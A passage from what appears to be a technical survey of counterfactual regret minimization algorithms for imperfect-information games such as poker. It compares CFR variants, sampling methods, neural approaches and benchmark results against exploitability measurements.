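| 6 | 27.7 billion | 200 million | 75 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 276 billion | 750 million | 261 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.65 trillion | 2 billion | 326 (four processors) | 2.2 |

A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale. A player with an edge of 10 needs over a million hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead. Since the number of hands needed is proportional to the inverse square of the edge, a player with an edge of 2.2 would need about 20 million.

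The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of information sets. The bound for poker without sampling doesn't depend on the number of card classes, but the bound for the sampled version grows with the square root of the number of classes in the last betting round, because a class's regrets change only in rounds that deal it. The number of rounds needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of classes. However, sampling reduces the work per round by nearly the square of that number, which more than offsets the extra rounds. Exploitability also fell faster than the 1/√T rate that the theory guarantees. In the largest game, it fell about sixfold between 200 million and 2 billion rounds, whereas that rate would give roughly threefold.

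All these figures assume an opponent who groups cards in the same way, which a real opponent doesn't have to do. In 2007 nobody could compute a best response in the full game. But Zinkevich and colleagues did compute strategies that won 52.5 per hand from S2298, an earlier program that played an equilibrium strategy for an abstraction slightly smaller than the five-class one. An exploitability of 3.4 inside an abstraction is therefore good evidence that the algorithm works, but weak evidence about how the strategy would fare against a determined opponent.

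### Faster rules for the same values

As before, D(a) is the running regret total of action a at an information set, and d(a) is its regret in the latest round. Under regret matching, an action that does badly early on can build up a large negative total, and the player may then not try it again until after many good rounds.

Tammelin (2014), in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*, removed this delay by resetting negative totals to zero after every round:

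D(a) ← max( D(a) + d(a), 0 ).

Tammelin found that CFR+ was typically ten or more times as fast as earlier methods. CFR+ also updates the players in turn instead of together, and it weights round t by t in the average strategy, so the second half of the run carries about three quarters of the weight. According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, this averaging is provably sound for CFR+ but not for CFR in general.

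Discounted CFR shrinks old regret totals instead of resetting negative ones to zero. In round t, it multiplies positive totals by t^α/(t^α + 1) and negative totals by t^β/(t^β + 1). With α = 1.5 and β = 0, a positive total keeps 99.9% of its value in round 100, while a negative total halves every round. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reported a variant that beat CFR+ in every game tested.

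Predictive CFR+, which Farina, Kroer and Sandholm introduced in 2021, keeps the totals of CFR+ but counts the latest regret a second time when choosing a strategy:

probability of a ∝ max( D(a) + d(a), 0 ), where D(a) already includes d(a).

The extra d(a) is a forecast that the next round will resemble the last one. The player uses it for one round and then drops it.

The opening decision with the Queen in Kuhn poker shows what these rules do. After two rounds in which both players update together, starting from coin tosses, player 1 has these totals:

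| | Total for bet | Total for check | Probability of checking in round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 1/8 | 1/24 | 1/4 |
| CFR+ | 1/8 | 1/6 | 4/7 |
| Predictive CFR+ | 1/8 | 1/6 | 8/11 |

In Kuhn's solution, player 1 always checks with a Queen. CFR's total regret for checking still includes the negative regret from the first round, which CFR+ has reset to zero. Predictive CFR+ has also reset it, and it predicts that checking will continue to do well.

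CFR+ was fast enough for limit hold'em. Bowling and colleagues used it in 2015 to compute a near-equilibrium of the two-player game, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* still described in 2021 as the largest solved game of hidden information played by humans. Their program, Cepheus, divided the work among several computers (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*). One handled the first two betting rounds and sent probabilities to the others, which each worked through a part of the later game and sent values back. Because the solution covers the full game, its exploitability doesn't have the weakness of the 2007 figures.

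### How the rules compare

Li and Huang ran four rules on twelve games for 1,000 rounds each. The table gives exploitability for six of the games when the players update in turn, in millionths of each game's unit of payoff. The two hold'em games are simplified endgames of no-limit poker.

| Game | CFR | CFR+ | Discounted CFR | Predictive CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 618 | 87 | 199 | 0.02 |
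| Battleship | 4,030 | 825 | 818 | 0.2 |
| Goofspiel, five cards | 14,400 | 386 | 273 | 62 |
| Liar's dice, five sides | 5,570 | 46 | 17 | 83 |
| Hold'em, last betting round | 5,350 | 584 | 85 | 551 |
| Hold'em, last two rounds | 52,500 | 933 | 270 | 994 |

All three newer rules beat CFR in every row, usually by a factor of ten or more. Their ranking depends on the game. In Kuhn poker, predictive CFR+ was about 4,000 times less exploitable than CFR+, but in the larger hold'em endgame it was slightly more exploitable. Predictive CFR+ and discounted CFR each came first in six of the twelve games.

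Results from very small games call for caution. Kuhn poker has twelve information sets, so a rule can outperform others by computing a few probabilities to many decimal places. The difference between 87 millionths of a chip and 0.02 millionths would never matter to a player, and it is a poor guide to which rule to use on a game with millions of decisions.

### Why updating in turn helps

When the players update in turn, player 1 changes his strategy first, and player 2 then computes her values against the new one. Updating in turn gave lower exploitability in 44 of Li and Huang's 48 comparisons at equal numbers of rounds, and in 41 when they counted each round of updating in turn as two.

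The argument that low regret leads to equilibrium doesn't cover this order as it stands. That argument cancelled player 1's average payoff against player 2's, and both came from the same pairs of strategies. Now player 1's regret uses his payoff from xᵗ against yᵗ, and player 2's uses the payoff from xᵗ⁺¹ against yᵗ. The payoffs no longer cancel, and the sum becomes

2 × exploitability = R₁ + R₂ − G,

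G = (1/T) × Σ [ u₁(xᵗ⁺¹, yᵗ) − u₁(xᵗ, yᵗ) ],

where player 1's average strategy now runs over x², …, xᵀ⁺¹. G is the average amount by which player 1's update improves his payoff against player 2's current strategy. If an update rule could make G negative, low regret would no longer be enough. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) supplied the missing correctness proof, which shows that G can't be negative under the CFR+ rule.

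The order is safe, but that doesn't explain a roughly 10- to 100-fold speedup. A popular explanation is that player 2 gains by seeing player 1's next strategy early, much as she would from a perfect forecast. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, tested this by giving player 2 the same fresh information in two ways. In one version, she added the regret against player 1's new strategy to her stored totals, as in ordinary alternation. In the other, she used that regret only as a forecast for one round, and added the regret against his old strategy to her stored totals instead.

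They ran both versions on 47 matrix games, in which each player makes a single choice, and on three sequential games. If the explanation were right, the two versions should perform about equally. The table shows how many times higher the final exploitability was than with ordinary alternation:

| | Both update together | Fresh information used only as a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 47 matrix games (median) | 41 | 33 |
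| Kuhn poker | 119 | 75 |
| Leduc poker | 321 | about 1,500 |

Using the fresh information only as a forecast recovered little of the speedup in the matrix games and Kuhn poker, and it made the results worse in Leduc, a larger poker game with a six-card deck.

The stored totals explain much of the difference. Suppose player 2 has totals of 50 for each of two actions, and the latest regrets are 1 and −1. Adding them moves her from playing the first action half the time to playing it 51% of the time. If her totals are close to zero, the same regrets move her immediately to a pure strategy. In a family of two-by-two games that Li and Huang studied, the forecasting player's totals stayed near zero, and she typically played a pure strategy in about half of the later rounds. With ordinary alternation, the totals grew and the strategies settled into a slow spiral around the equilibrium. Li and Huang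 prove a lasting separation between the two methods only under conditions they checked numerically, so this part of the explanation is still incomplete.

Making half of the fresh information permanent brought the median exploitability within a factor of 1.7 of full alternation. Old information had a much larger effect, since the median exploitability rose by a factor of 2.6 when player 2 responded to a mixture containing just 1% of player 1's previous strategy.

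Forecasting by both players is a source of speed separate from alternation. Forecasting alone beat alternation alone by a median factor of 7.7 in the matrix games and by a factor of 14 in Kuhn poker, but in Leduc, methods that forecast without alternating were 19 to 70 times worse than alternation. In the matrix games, combining the two gave about a third of the exploitability of the better one alone, which helps explain why predictive CFR+ normally uses both.

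Li and Huang had predicted that the large differences in Leduc would also appear in the third sequential game, liar's dice, but they did not. Alternation's advantage over updating together was eightfold in the smallest version, fivefold in a larger one and threefold in the largest. These three measurements come from one family of games, but they suggest that the factors found in small games may not carry over to big ones.

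### Using the latest strategy instead of the average

All the methods so far output an average strategy, which requires storing a second table as large as the table of regrets. The latest strategy could be used instead if it converged, but under CFR+ and predictive CFR+ it can cycle forever, even in a three-by-three matrix game.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that seemed to avoid this. Each player keeps a list of non-negative regret totals, whose length is the square root of the sum of their squares. A round has three steps:

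1. Add the payoff forecast for each action to its total, then subtract the same number from every action, chosen so that the positive totals keep their old length.
2. Play each action in proportion to its positive total.
3. Correct the totals by the difference between actual and forecast payoffs, relative to the average difference under the strategy just played, and reset negative totals to zero.

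The method is called scale-invariant regret matching because multiplying every payoff in the game by ten multiplies every total by ten and leaves the strategies unchanged. The length can only grow, and as it grows, a correction of a given size moves the strategy less, so the length acts as a step size that needs no tuning.

In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026), Li and Huang prove that in every two-player zero-sum matrix game, the length levels off and the latest strategies converge to a single equilibrium. If the equilibrium is unique and the final step size is small enough, the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor each round, and they give a formula for that factor. They tested these results on 216 random matrix games. The step-size condition held in all 184 games where they could measure the limit, and the median ratio between the predicted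 and measured rates was 1.000.

They also converted Kuhn poker into Kuhn's table of 27 rows and 64 columns. The formula predicts that the error falls by 5% a round, or tenfold every 45 rounds, and the measured rate matched this to within half a percent. The theorem about the rate doesn't cover this case, because player 1 has a family of equilibrium strategies.

In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, Li and Huang (2026) study a version that uses the last round's payoffs as the forecast, so it evaluates the game once per round instead of twice. They prove a similar local rate for matrix games and find that, when the steps are small, having the players update in turn roughly doubles the number of correct digits gained per round. They prove this advantage of alternation, but for a different rule from CFR+.

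Sequential games are harder because the values at one information set depend on the player's strategy at later ones. Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, prove that the latest strategies of the version that takes less computation also approach equilibrium in sequential games, and that the exploitability of its average strategies falls in proportion to 1/T. But their proof assumes "full reach", which makes the weight on every information set positive. The weights are not always positive, as the earlier example of a player who ends the game at once showed.

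Under the same assumption, Sullins and Kash prove that the lowest exploitability of any single round's strategies falls at least as fast as 1/√T, but they give no rate for the latest strategies. Li and Huang applied scale-invariant regret matching at each information set and estimated that the error shrank by 13% a round in Kuhn poker but only by about 0.001% in a five-rank version of Leduc. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes about 230,000 rounds. The estimate leaves out any component of the error that shrinks more slowly, so the true rate in that game could be worse. For now, the case for using the latest strategies instead of the average is much less certain in sequential games than in matrix games, where it is strong.

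### Update rules written by a language model

People designed all the rules above. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaEvolve to design new ones. AlphaEvolve has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions with the best scores. The model could change how CFR accumulates regrets, how it turns them into a strategy and how it averages the strategies. The score was exploitability after 1,000 rounds on four training games.

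The search produced a rule called VAD-CFR. On 18 games, including the four used for training, it had the lowest exploitability in 15 when compared with seven rules designed by people. Li and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time and found that three of them did most of the work on new games. They combined these in a simpler rule, WOP-CFR, which plays

probability of a ∝ max( m × D(a) + d(a)/(1 + t/100), 0 )^1.5.

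Here m is a discount like those in discounted CFR, with α = 1.5 and β = −0.1. The second term is a forecast that fades over time. The rule also leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average.

These are mostly familiar ideas in a new combination. A negative total still keeps 39% of its value in round 100, compared with 50% when β = 0, though Li and colleagues call this discounting extreme. The delay in averaging mattered most. Removing it from VAD-CFR raised exploitability about a hundredfold on the test games. But every score came from round 1,000, so a rule that starts averaging at round 500 may partly reflect that stopping point. Runs of 10,000 or 100,000 rounds would help settle this.

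The simpler rule was about six times worse than VAD-CFR on the training games but about 24% better on the test games, which suggests that some of the language model's additions overfit the training games. The results come from a single search, and neither rule has a convergence proof. The need to compute exploitability exactly also limited the experiments to games with fewer than 350,000 information sets.

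### Faster passes through the tree

Graphics processors (GPUs) can also speed up CFR without changing the values it computes. Kim and Sandholm rewrote the algorithm as a series of matrix operations, which suit GPUs. On seven games, their program was up to 3,413 times faster than the OpenSpiel library's C++ version.

*GPU-CFR* goes further by laying out the tree in memory once, since it never changes from round to round, and multiplying each final payoff by its chance probability in advance. The program then processes all histories at the same depth together, so the number of steps in a pass depends on the tree's depth and hardly at all on its width. On eight test games, Li and Huang measured it running at 30 to 80 times the speed of Kim and Sandholm's program on the same type of processor. On the larger of the two hold'em endgames, a round of CFR+ took 0.4 milliseconds.

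The advantage depends on the shape of the game tree. In Kuhn poker, an ordinary C++ program on one processor core was 14 times faster than the GPU, which spent most of its time starting operations too small to keep it busy. On a full-size poker endgame with 36 million histories, nearly all of them endings, Kim and Sandholm's program finished 1,000 rounds in 12 seconds, against 14.

Both programs must still hold the whole tree in memory. GPU-CFR uses about 570 bytes per history, so a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold roughly 140 million histories.

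## Experiments with sampled values, and the case for other payoffs

Programs that keep the whole game tree in memory can't handle the largest games. A program can instead work through a small random part of the tree in each round and estimate the counterfactual values from it. Zinkevich and colleagues did this in 2007 by sampling the cards. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009), Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues generalised the idea into a family of methods they called Monte Carlo CFR.

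The estimates are right on average but can be very noisy. Partly for this reason, some researchers now argue that programs that learn from sampled play should use a different kind of value.

### Estimating values from a single hand

Outcome sampling, the version that does the least work per round, plays one hand and updates only the information sets along it. Let q(z) be the probability that the sampled hand ends at z. If the hand passes through a history h in I and player 1 takes action a there, the program records

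ṽ(I,a) = π₋₁(h) × π(ha → z) × u₁(z) / q(z),

and it records 0 for the actions that the hand did not take. The numerator is what the ending z contributes to v(I,a). The program samples z with probability q(z), so the division cancels on average, and the expected value of ṽ(I,a) is the sum of the numerators over all endings, which is v(I,a). This works for any sampling probabilities, provided that every ending that contributes to the value has some chance of coming up.

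Suppose both players toss coins in Kuhn poker and the program samples hands in the same way. The dealer gives player 1 the Queen and player 2 the Jack, player 1 checks, player 2 bets and player 1 calls. This hand has probability 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/48. The numerator is 1/12 × 2 = 1/6, so the program records 8 for calling and 0 for folding. Four different hands pass through this information set, each with probability 1/48:

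| Player 2's card | Player 1's answer | Estimate for fold | Estimate for call | Estimated regret for not calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | call | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| King | call | 0 | −8 | −4 |
| Jack | fold | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| King | fold | −4 | 0 | 2 |

All other hands add zero to the set's totals. The averages are therefore −8/48 = −1/6 for folding, 0 for calling and 4/48 = 1/12 for the regret, the same values that the full pass through the tree gave.

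### Why the estimates are noisy

No payoff in Kuhn poker is larger than 2, but these estimates reach 8, because the few hands that pass through the set have to make up for all those that miss it. When the program samples from the players' current strategies, the factors for chance and player 2 cancel and the estimate becomes

ṽ(I,a) = u₁(z) / [ π₁(I) × σ₁(I,a) ].

This form is practical because player 1 can compute it without knowing player 2's strategy. But π₁(I) may be tiny, which makes the recorded values large. If player 1 checks a Queen only one time in a hundred, the program records 400 or −400 whenever he calls.

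The true difference between calling and folding here is 1/6. If every decision is a coin toss, a program must sample about 120 hands before the standard error of its estimated difference is as small as the difference itself. If player 1 checks a Queen only one time in a hundred, the program must sample about 6,000.

In a longer game the denominator is a product of many probabilities. Lanctot and colleagues prove that outcome sampling still drives average regret to zero at the usual 1/√T rate, but their bound contains the factor 1/δ, where δ is the smallest sampling probability of any relevant ending. This factor is 48 for Kuhn poker with coin tosses, and it grows exponentially with the length of the game. The bound is lowest when every ending is sampled about equally often. In their experiments, however, choosing a random action 60% of the time and following the current strategy otherwise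 worked well in all four games, so some bias towards likely endings helped.

### External sampling

External sampling removes the division. To update player 1, the program samples the cards and one action at each of player 2's decisions, but it tries all of player 1's actions. The sampling probability of an ending is then π₋₁(z), which cancels the same factor in the numerator. The program therefore records only the average payoff after each action, given the sampled cards and replies. If player 2 has the Jack and bets after a check, the program records 2 for calling and −1 for folding. If she has the King and bets, it records −2 and −1. Each case has probability 1/12, so the averages are again 0 for calling and −1/6 for folding.

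These estimates never exceed the payoffs. About 30 samples bring the standard error down to the size of the difference, no matter how rarely player 1 checks a Queen.

Lanctot and colleagues also tighten the bound for CFR without sampling. They replace the number of information sets with M, which is calculated by grouping the player's information sets by the actions he has taken so far and adding up the square roots of the group sizes. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has three sets before he has acted and three after he checks, so M is 2√3, or about 3.5 instead of 6. The number of rounds needed to guarantee an average regret of 0.01 falls from 11.52 million to 3.84 million. External sampling satisfies the same bound multiplied by a constant, which is 7.3 for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability.

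The extra rounds are cheap, as the time per round in the 2009 experiments shows:

| Game | Histories | Full pass | External sampling | Outcome sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-card poker, 500 cards | 22 million | 28 s | 0.099 ms | 0.046 ms |
| Goofspiel, seven cards | 98 million | 110 s | 150 ms | 0.150 ms |
| Latent tic-tac-toe (each move stays hidden for a turn) | 70 million | 38 s | 70 ms | 0.062 ms |
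| Princess and Monster (a chase in the dark) | 92 million | 120 s | 28 ms | 0.085 ms |

In Goofspiel, both sampling methods brought exploitability below 0.25 after visiting a few million histories, while CFR with full passes needed 2.5 billion. External sampling beat full passes in all four games, though only narrowly in latent tic-tac-toe. Outcome sampling was the best method in Goofspiel but did worse than full passes in latent tic-tac-toe. Lanctot and colleagues could not say which features of a game favour which method.

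When the players make about equally many decisions, external sampling still visits roughly the square root of the number of histories each round. Liu and colleagues calculate that in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and about 10⁵³⁵ histories, it would visit more than 10²⁰⁰ information sets per round, whereas a single game passes through at most 4,000.

### Baselines that reduce the noise

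For games like that, a program has to learn from single plays and reduce the noise in some other way. Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, give each action a baseline b, which is a running guess at its value. Let ξ be the probability of sampling the action and û the value estimated from the rest of the hand. If the hand takes the action, the program uses

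b + (û − b)/ξ,

and otherwise it uses b instead of 0. The average is û for any b, so a bad guess does not introduce bias, although it can make the noise worse.

Say player 2 has the Jack, so calling is worth 2, and the program samples each answer half the time. Without a baseline, it records 4 or 0 for calling. With a baseline of 1.5, it records 2.5 or 1.5, and with a baseline of 2, it always records 2.

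The program uses the corrected value at one decision as û at the decision before it, so good baselines late in the hand also help earlier. Schmid and colleagues tested the method on Leduc poker, using an average of recent estimates as the baseline. Combined with CFR+, it needed 250 times fewer rounds than ordinary Monte Carlo CFR to reach the same exploitability, and the variance of the estimates fell about a thousandfold. The gain was very small unless the program both passed corrected values back to earlier decisions and kept a separate baseline for each action.

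Before this, CFR+ had done no better than CFR under sampling, and in Leduc it fell behind after about 10 million rounds. This is probably because resetting negative totals to zero throws away unlucky estimates and keeps lucky ones, so noise alone can push a total upwards.

Baselines correct only for what happens from the information set onwards. The program still multiplies its estimate by π₋₁(h) and divides by the probability of sampling h, so if player 1 checks a Queen only one time in a hundred and the program samples from his strategy, a factor of 100 remains. Liu and colleagues object to baselines because the estimates can still be very large, even though their variance falls.

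### Spreading the deals more evenly

Luck in the cards adds noise under external sampling too. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, reduce it by changing how the program draws chance events. Each point in the tree where chance moves gets its own random starting number φ between 0 and 1. On visit n, counting from zero, the program computes

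(φ + 0.618… × n) mod 1

and picks the outcome whose share of the interval from 0 to 1 contains the result. The constant is the golden ratio minus one, which spreads successive numbers very evenly.

Kuhn poker has six equally likely deals, so each gets a sixth of the interval from 0 to 1. Starting from φ = 0, the first seven numbers are 0, 0.618, 0.236, 0.854, 0.472, 0.090 and 0.708, which cover all six deals. Seven independent draws would cover them all only about 5% of the time. Over N visits, the error in an outcome's frequency shrinks roughly like log(N)/N, compared with 1/√N for independent draws.

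The change lowered final exploitability by 28% in Kuhn poker, 25% in standard Leduc and 4% in a small version of Goofspiel. Li and colleagues found no clear effect in liar's dice, a reduced form of hold'em or four endgames of no-limit hold'em. The gains are modest compared with those from baselines, but the change adds no measurable time and needs no tuning.

The theory covers less than the experiments do. The current strategies depend on past draws, and the next draw depends on the same φ, so the estimates may be slightly biased. Li and colleagues prove the usual 1/√T guarantee for a version that restarts the sequence on every pass. But a pass reaches each chance point at most once, so restarting with a fresh φ makes the draws independent again and removes the benefit of using a sequence.

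### Networks trained on sampled values

All these methods store a table with an entry for every information set they visit. This is impossible in the largest games, so researchers train neural networks to generalise from the information sets seen in training to similar ones.

Deep CFR (2019) uses samples from Monte Carlo CFR to train a network to predict regrets. DREAM (2020) adds baselines and is model-free, meaning it learns only from games played to the end, without going back to try other actions. DREAM still divides by sampling probabilities, and according to Rudolph and colleagues, the resulting noise makes the targets hard for a network to learn, especially in games with many moves.

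Using networks also makes the average strategy harder to produce. Liu and colleagues describe two solutions. A program can store many past copies of the network and pick one at random before each game, which takes a lot of memory, or it can train a second network to imitate the average, which adds another source of error. In tests by Reddi and colleagues, Deep CFR came close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker within 100 rounds but did poorly in Leduc, a game small enough to solve with a table instead of a network.

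ESCHER, which McAleer and colleagues published in 2023, avoids the division. While updating player 1, it chooses that player's moves from a fixed policy f and samples chance and player 2 as usual. A history h in I comes up with probability f(I) × π₋₁(h), where f(I) is the fixed policy's own probability of reaching I. A network estimates the value of each action at that history, and the program adds up the regrets without weights. On average, each total is the sum of the counterfactual regrets multiplied by f(I). Since f(I) is the same for every action in every round, it cancels when regret matching turns the totals into probabilities.

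This gives the correct result in the earlier two-round example, where the totals for Q-values and trajectory Q-values both wrongly favoured folding a Queen to a bet. With a fixed policy that checks half the time, calling would have a positive average advantage of 1/2 × 1/24 = 1/48.

However, a fixed policy ignores everything the player has learned. If it chooses uniformly among four actions, it follows any particular line of ten moves about once in a million games. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that such a policy may seldom visit the positions that matter.

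### The case for trajectory Q-values

Liu and colleagues propose learning from trajectory Q-values instead. If a sampled hand takes action a at I, their estimate is the payoff divided by σ₁(I,a), the probability of that action, without also dividing by π₁(I). When player 1 checks one Queen in a hundred and then tosses a coin to decide whether to call, a call gives an estimate of 4 or −4 instead of 400 or −400.

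The smaller numbers carry no extra information about which action is better. The difference between calling and folding is also a hundred times smaller, so the program still needs about 6,000 hands to detect it. Liu and colleagues do get a limited range of targets, which matters when a network has to fit them, since a few values in the hundreds can disrupt everything else it has learned. But they lose the guarantee from the decomposition theorem, because the weight π₁(I) changes as player 1 learns, and totals over several rounds can then favour the wrong action.

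Their algorithm, Q-Function based Regret Minimization (QFR), restores a guarantee by making that weight change slowly. It updates the strategy slowly at early decisions and faster at later ones. In the two-round example, player 1's probability of checking a Queen fell from 1 to 1/4 in one round. Under QFR it would change only a little each round, so the trajectory Q-values at the later decision would keep nearly the same weight. QFR also gives every action a small minimum probability, so that play reaches every information set from time to time.

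QFR also adds a penalty for strategies that are far from random, such as the negative of their entropy. Earlier methods weighted the penalty at each information set by the player's own probability of reaching it. Liu and colleagues weight it by the full reach probability, which also includes the probabilities of chance's and the opponent's actions. A program can estimate the weighted penalty by summing the penalties at the information sets the hand passes through, again without dividing by a reach probability. The penalty draws play towards an equilibrium of the altered game and stops it from cycling. In the proof, this pull must outweigh the error caused by the changing weights.

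The theorem bounds the distance between the strategies and the equilibrium of the altered game, summed over T rounds. With suitable learning rates, this total grows only about as fast as √T, so in at least one round the distance is at most about 1/√T. Liu and colleagues call this best-iterate convergence, and it holds with high probability when the program learns from sampled hands. With a penalty of strength τ, the equilibrium of the altered game has an exploitability of order τ in the original game.

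Liu and colleagues suggest computing exploitability regularly to find the good round. That is easy in a small game, but nobody can compute exploitability exactly in the huge games that motivate sampling. The conditions on the learning rates are also demanding. The rate at a decision can be at most a small fraction of the rate at any decision that follows it, so the gap compounds with depth. If the fraction were one tenth, a decision ten levels below the opening would have to learn at least ten billion times as fast as the opening.

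Liu and colleagues ran QFR on Kuhn poker, Leduc, a small version of liar's dice and a two-by-two version of dark hex (a board game with hidden moves), with 100 runs per method. QFR had lower exploitability than CFR and CFR+ with outcome sampling in all four games. Another method, BalancedFTRL, beat QFR in liar's dice, with an exploitability of 0.167 against QFR's 0.174. These results are encouraging for QFR as a practical method, but the experiments used the same learning rate everywhere, so they don't test the schedule of learning rates on which the proof depends.

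They also leave open how much of the gain comes from the new values, because QFR adds a penalty that the CFR methods lack. Masaka, Sakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, added a similar penalty to a learner that kept counterfactual values and outcome sampling. They changed each payoff according to how far the player's strategy had moved from a reference strategy. The latest strategies were much more stable and less exploitable than without the penalty, so at least part of QFR's advantage may come from its penalty.

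### Convergence of the latest strategies

Best-iterate convergence gives no guarantee about the strategies a program has when it stops. Kalogiannis and Farina prove the stronger result in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (2025). A policy gradient method estimates how a small change in each action probability would affect the player's expected payoff, then moves the probabilities in the direction that raises that payoff.

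Such a method could get stuck, because the payoff contains products of a player's own probabilities, such as the probability of checking times the probability of calling. Kalogiannis and Farina use the fact that the payoff is linear in the sequence probabilities described earlier. If every information set has some minimum chance of being reached, a small change in sequence probabilities corresponds to a limited change in action probabilities. The payoff therefore has a substantial slope whenever a player is far from a best response, so there are no false peaks.

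To keep every information set reachable, each player, with probability γ, picks one of their own sets at random before the game. The player makes the moves that lead towards that set, then goes back to the current strategy. The players update in turn, one learning faster than the other, and both have a penalty like QFR's. The latest strategies then approach equilibrium.

The number of rounds and sampled hands is polynomial in the required accuracy and the other parameters, including 2 to the power of the tree's depth. Kalogiannis and Farina consider this polynomial in the size of the game because depth normally grows like the logarithm of size. That is true of trees that branch widely at every move, but in a game where one player can stop at each of n turns, the tree has only about 2n histories, far fewer than 2ⁿ. They acknowledge that their analysis is loose in places. In tests on four small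 games, their method compared well with CFR.

### Seven learners on five large games

By 2025, policy gradients had theoretical support in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues asked whether the specialised methods had ever been better in practice. Researchers had mostly compared them in tiny games such as Leduc, or by playing programs against each other in large ones. Head-to-head results can mislead because program A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. So Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with 6 to 27 million information sets each.

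One game is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. The others are tic-tac-toe and hex, both played on a three-by-three board with the opponent's moves hidden. Each of these two has a classical version, in which a player who picks an occupied cell chooses again, and an "abrupt" version, in which the player loses the turn.

They entered seven model-free learners:

- NFSP, from fictitious play, trains one network to respond to the opponent's average strategy and another to imitate the player's own average.
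- PSRO, from a method called double oracle, keeps a growing list of strategies, solves the small game between them and trains a best response to the solution.
- ESCHER comes from CFR.
- R-NaD uses a penalty that keeps strategies close to a reference strategy, which it updates from time to time.
- PPO, PPG and MMD are generic policy gradient methods.

MMD, short for magnetic mirror descent, shows what the generic methods have in common. Its new strategy at a decision maximises

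expected value − α × (distance from a reference strategy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current strategy).

The middle term encourages randomness when the reference strategy is uniform, and the last term limits the step size. PPO and PPG, developed for single-agent problems, do both by other means.

Rudolph and colleagues tested 50 settings for each learner, 350 in all, and ran every setting three times on each game for 10 million steps. They then ran the five best settings for each learner and game ten more times. In total, the experiments took 7,000 runs and 345,000 hours of processor time.

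The generic policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability, with little difference among them. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly except for occasional runs in classical dark hex, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. Matches between the trained programs gave much the same ranking.

Rudolph and colleagues plot most of these scores without listing them, but they tabulate PSRO's, along with those of solvers that use the complete game and store their strategies in tables. This table gives exploitability for the board games, with the solvers' scores after 512 rounds:

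| Game | CFR | Discounted CFR | Fictitious play | PSRO, best tenth of settings | PSRO, median setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hex | 0.0000004 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000002 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.030 | 0.0010 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.011 | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.016 | 0.0004 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

A tenth of PSRO's settings scored at or below the figure in the fifth column. The worst possible score is 1. PSRO did worse when it trained each new strategy for up to 20 times longer. For comparison, Rudolph and colleagues' version of MMD had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex when they checked it against earlier work.

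Exact counterfactual values therefore still gave by far the best strategies in these games. Discounted CFR was hundreds of times less exploitable than MMD in phantom tic-tac-toe, and Rudolph and colleagues used it to compute the near-equilibrium strategies for their matches. Discounted CFR needs the rules of the game and a table of several million entries, and each evaluation of the whole game took 30 to 90 seconds, so 512 rounds would take several hours. This is feasible in the benchmark's games, but the benchmark is meant to compare methods for games where it is impossible.

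### How far the result reaches

Rudolph and colleagues say that their results support the case for generic policy gradients but don't establish it. Four of the five games are closely related, none is a form of poker, and the board games have no chance moves. They tested only one learner from each specialised family, although dozens of variants exist. In preliminary tests, every method was still improving at 10 million steps. For most settings, they tried values only up to eight times larger or smaller than the defaults, so a method that needed values further away would have looked worse than it is.

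ESCHER was the only entrant derived from CFR, as Deep CFR and DREAM did not take part. ESCHER's failure counts against it, at least with these settings and this amount of training, but is weak evidence against counterfactual values in general. It can't show that dividing by small probabilities limits such learners, because ESCHER was designed to avoid that. Its fixed sampling policy is a more plausible cause. Work on CFR-derived methods has continued, and Li, Chen and Huang cite a 2026 method that adds discounting of old regrets to Deep CFR.

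The settings may also explain why earlier studies found policy gradients so poor. Popular software libraries set the coefficient on PPO's reward for randomness between 0 and 0.01 by default, but Rudolph and colleagues got the best average results between 0.05 and 0.2. Reddi and colleagues, however, found that plain PPO oscillated in both Kuhn poker and Leduc, and that combining it with NFSP gave lower exploitability. This seems to conflict with Rudolph and colleagues' results, but Kuhn poker and Leduc are also much smaller games. In Leduc, a program repeatedly meets the same few hundred decisions and has to get their probabilities exactly right, while in a game with millions of information sets it has to play sensibly at decisions it has never seen. Running PPO on Leduc with a larger reward for randomness would show how much of the disagreement comes from the settings.

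A direct test of the values would keep the network, penalty and sampling the same and change only whether the program learns from counterfactual values or trajectory Q-values. QFR would suit this test because Liu and colleagues prove that, with exact values, its update converges in the same best-iterate sense for counterfactual values, Q-values and trajectory Q-values.

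## Experiments that split the game and learn the values at the cut

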